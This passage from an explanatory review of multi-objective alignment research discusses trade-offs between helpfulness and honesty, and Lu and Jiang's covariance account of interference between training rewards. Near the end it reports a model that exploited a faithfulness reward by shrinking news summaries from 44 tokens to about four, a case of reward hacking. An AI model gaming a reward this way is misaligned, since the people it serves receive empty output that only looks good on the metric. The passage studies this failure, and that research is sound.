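Shen and colleagues provide more direct evidence about honesty. They had a model write its answer in short steps, drafting five continuations at each step and keeping the one a reward model scored highest. They did this before and after training the model on both objectives and truthfulness.

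| Model | Continuations chosen for | Helpfulness | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | nothing | 0.575 | 0.304 |
| Original | helpfulness | 0.671 | 0.405 |
| Original | honesty | 0.645 | 0.469 |
| Trained | helpfulness | 0.717 | 0.455 |
| Trained | honesty | 0.697 | 0.520 |

Choosing continuations for either quality raised both scores, so the original model's answers had plenty of room to improve on both. Of the second and third rows, one is more helpful and the other more honest, but the last row scores higher than either of them on both qualities. The trade-off between those two rows therefore reflected the limits of what the original model could write, and a better model could improve on both scores. A similar gap appeared between the two trained versions, and we can't tell from the experiment whether further training would close it too.

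The reward models that chose the continuations apparently also scored the finished answers, so the usual caution about reward models applies here as well. Average scores also don't show how many prompts have a single answer that is best on both qualities. Finding an answer that really is best on both proves that a prompt has no unavoidable conflict, but a search may fail only because the model wasn't good enough to find one. If someone checks the winning answers, searches like these can therefore set an upper limit on the share of prompts with an unavoidable conflict, but they can't establish that any particular conflict is unavoidable.

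### Interference without a mistaken judge

Judges' errors don't seem to cause all training interference. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) still found interference when they used simple rules for every reward except harmlessness, which a toxicity classifier scored. They chose this setup to avoid the noise that language-model judges and learned preference models would add.

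Their main experiment used mathematics problems and three rewards, each either 0 or 1. The accuracy reward depended on whether the final answer was correct, the clarity reward on whether the response contained listed steps or words such as "first" and "then", and the conciseness reward on whether the response was shorter than the average so far. The researchers trained three small models with each of ten ways of combining the rewards. In 19 of the 30 runs, accuracy fell well below its peak while another objective improved. Neither clarity nor conciseness fell this way in any run.

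Training on several objectives caused most of the loss in accuracy. One model ended with an accuracy of 0.535 when accuracy was the only reward, but 0.359 when the researchers weighted accuracy and two other rewards equally.

Lu and Jiang explain interference with a result about covariance, which measures whether two quantities tend to rise and fall together. Each training step makes answers with a high total reward more common. For a small step of size η, the change in any one objective is approximately

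$$\text{change in objective}\approx\eta\times\operatorname{Cov}(\text{reward for that objective},\ \text{total reward})$$

The covariance is calculated over the answers that the model currently writes to each prompt, then averaged over prompts. Accuracy improves if accurate answers tend to have higher totals than inaccurate ones, and falls if they tend to have lower totals. Suppose a model gives three kinds of answer to a problem:

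| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity | Conciseness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and correct, no listed steps | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Short and wrong, with listed steps | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Short and correct, with listed steps | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The third answer is best on everything, so the conflict is avoidable. But suppose the model writes it only 10% of the time and splits the rest equally between the other two. The covariance between accuracy and the total is then −0.16, and accuracy starts to fall because the wrong answer usually beats the long correct one. Accuracy rises if the model writes the third answer more than one-third of the time; at 40%, for example, the covariance is +0.03.

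The rewards are identical in both cases, so the interference depends entirely on how often the model already writes the best answer. In principle, the model would eventually settle on the third answer because it has the highest total. But a model that almost never writes that answer may settle on the short wrong one first. Lu and Jiang's analysis of longer-term training also suggests that progress can stall when a model gives the best answer little probability.

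Their experiments support this explanation only in part. When they trained a model to follow instructions, its helpfulness score had a negative covariance with the total on 42% of prompts and fell slightly, as the theory predicts. On the mathematics problems, negative covariances were very rare, but accuracy still dropped from its peak. The formula describes a single small step and doesn't predict the effect of many steps.

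Changing the model gives better evidence that the conflict was avoidable. Eighteen of the 19 cases of interference occurred in two Qwen2.5 models. With the same problems and rules, eight of the ten methods improved accuracy, clarity and conciseness together in the newer Qwen3-1.7B. In a larger Qwen3 model, accuracy rose from 0.31 to 0.80 while answers shortened from about 1,900 tokens to 650.

Lu and Jiang did not test honesty, and their rules are consistent but don't always measure what they should. "Helpfulness", for instance, is a word count with an upper limit. The conciseness rule keeps rewarding answers that are shorter than the average so far, which can push a model towards saying almost nothing.

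This happened when they trained a model to summarise news articles, the experiment closest to a conflict between honesty and helpfulness. Coverage measured how much of a reference summary the model reproduced, and faithfulness measured how much of the model's summary matched the reference. The summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about four. Faithfulness rose from 0.16 to 0.79, because such a short summary contains little that can be wrong, while coverage fell from 0.24 to 0.05. The reference summary itself would have scored 1 on both measures.
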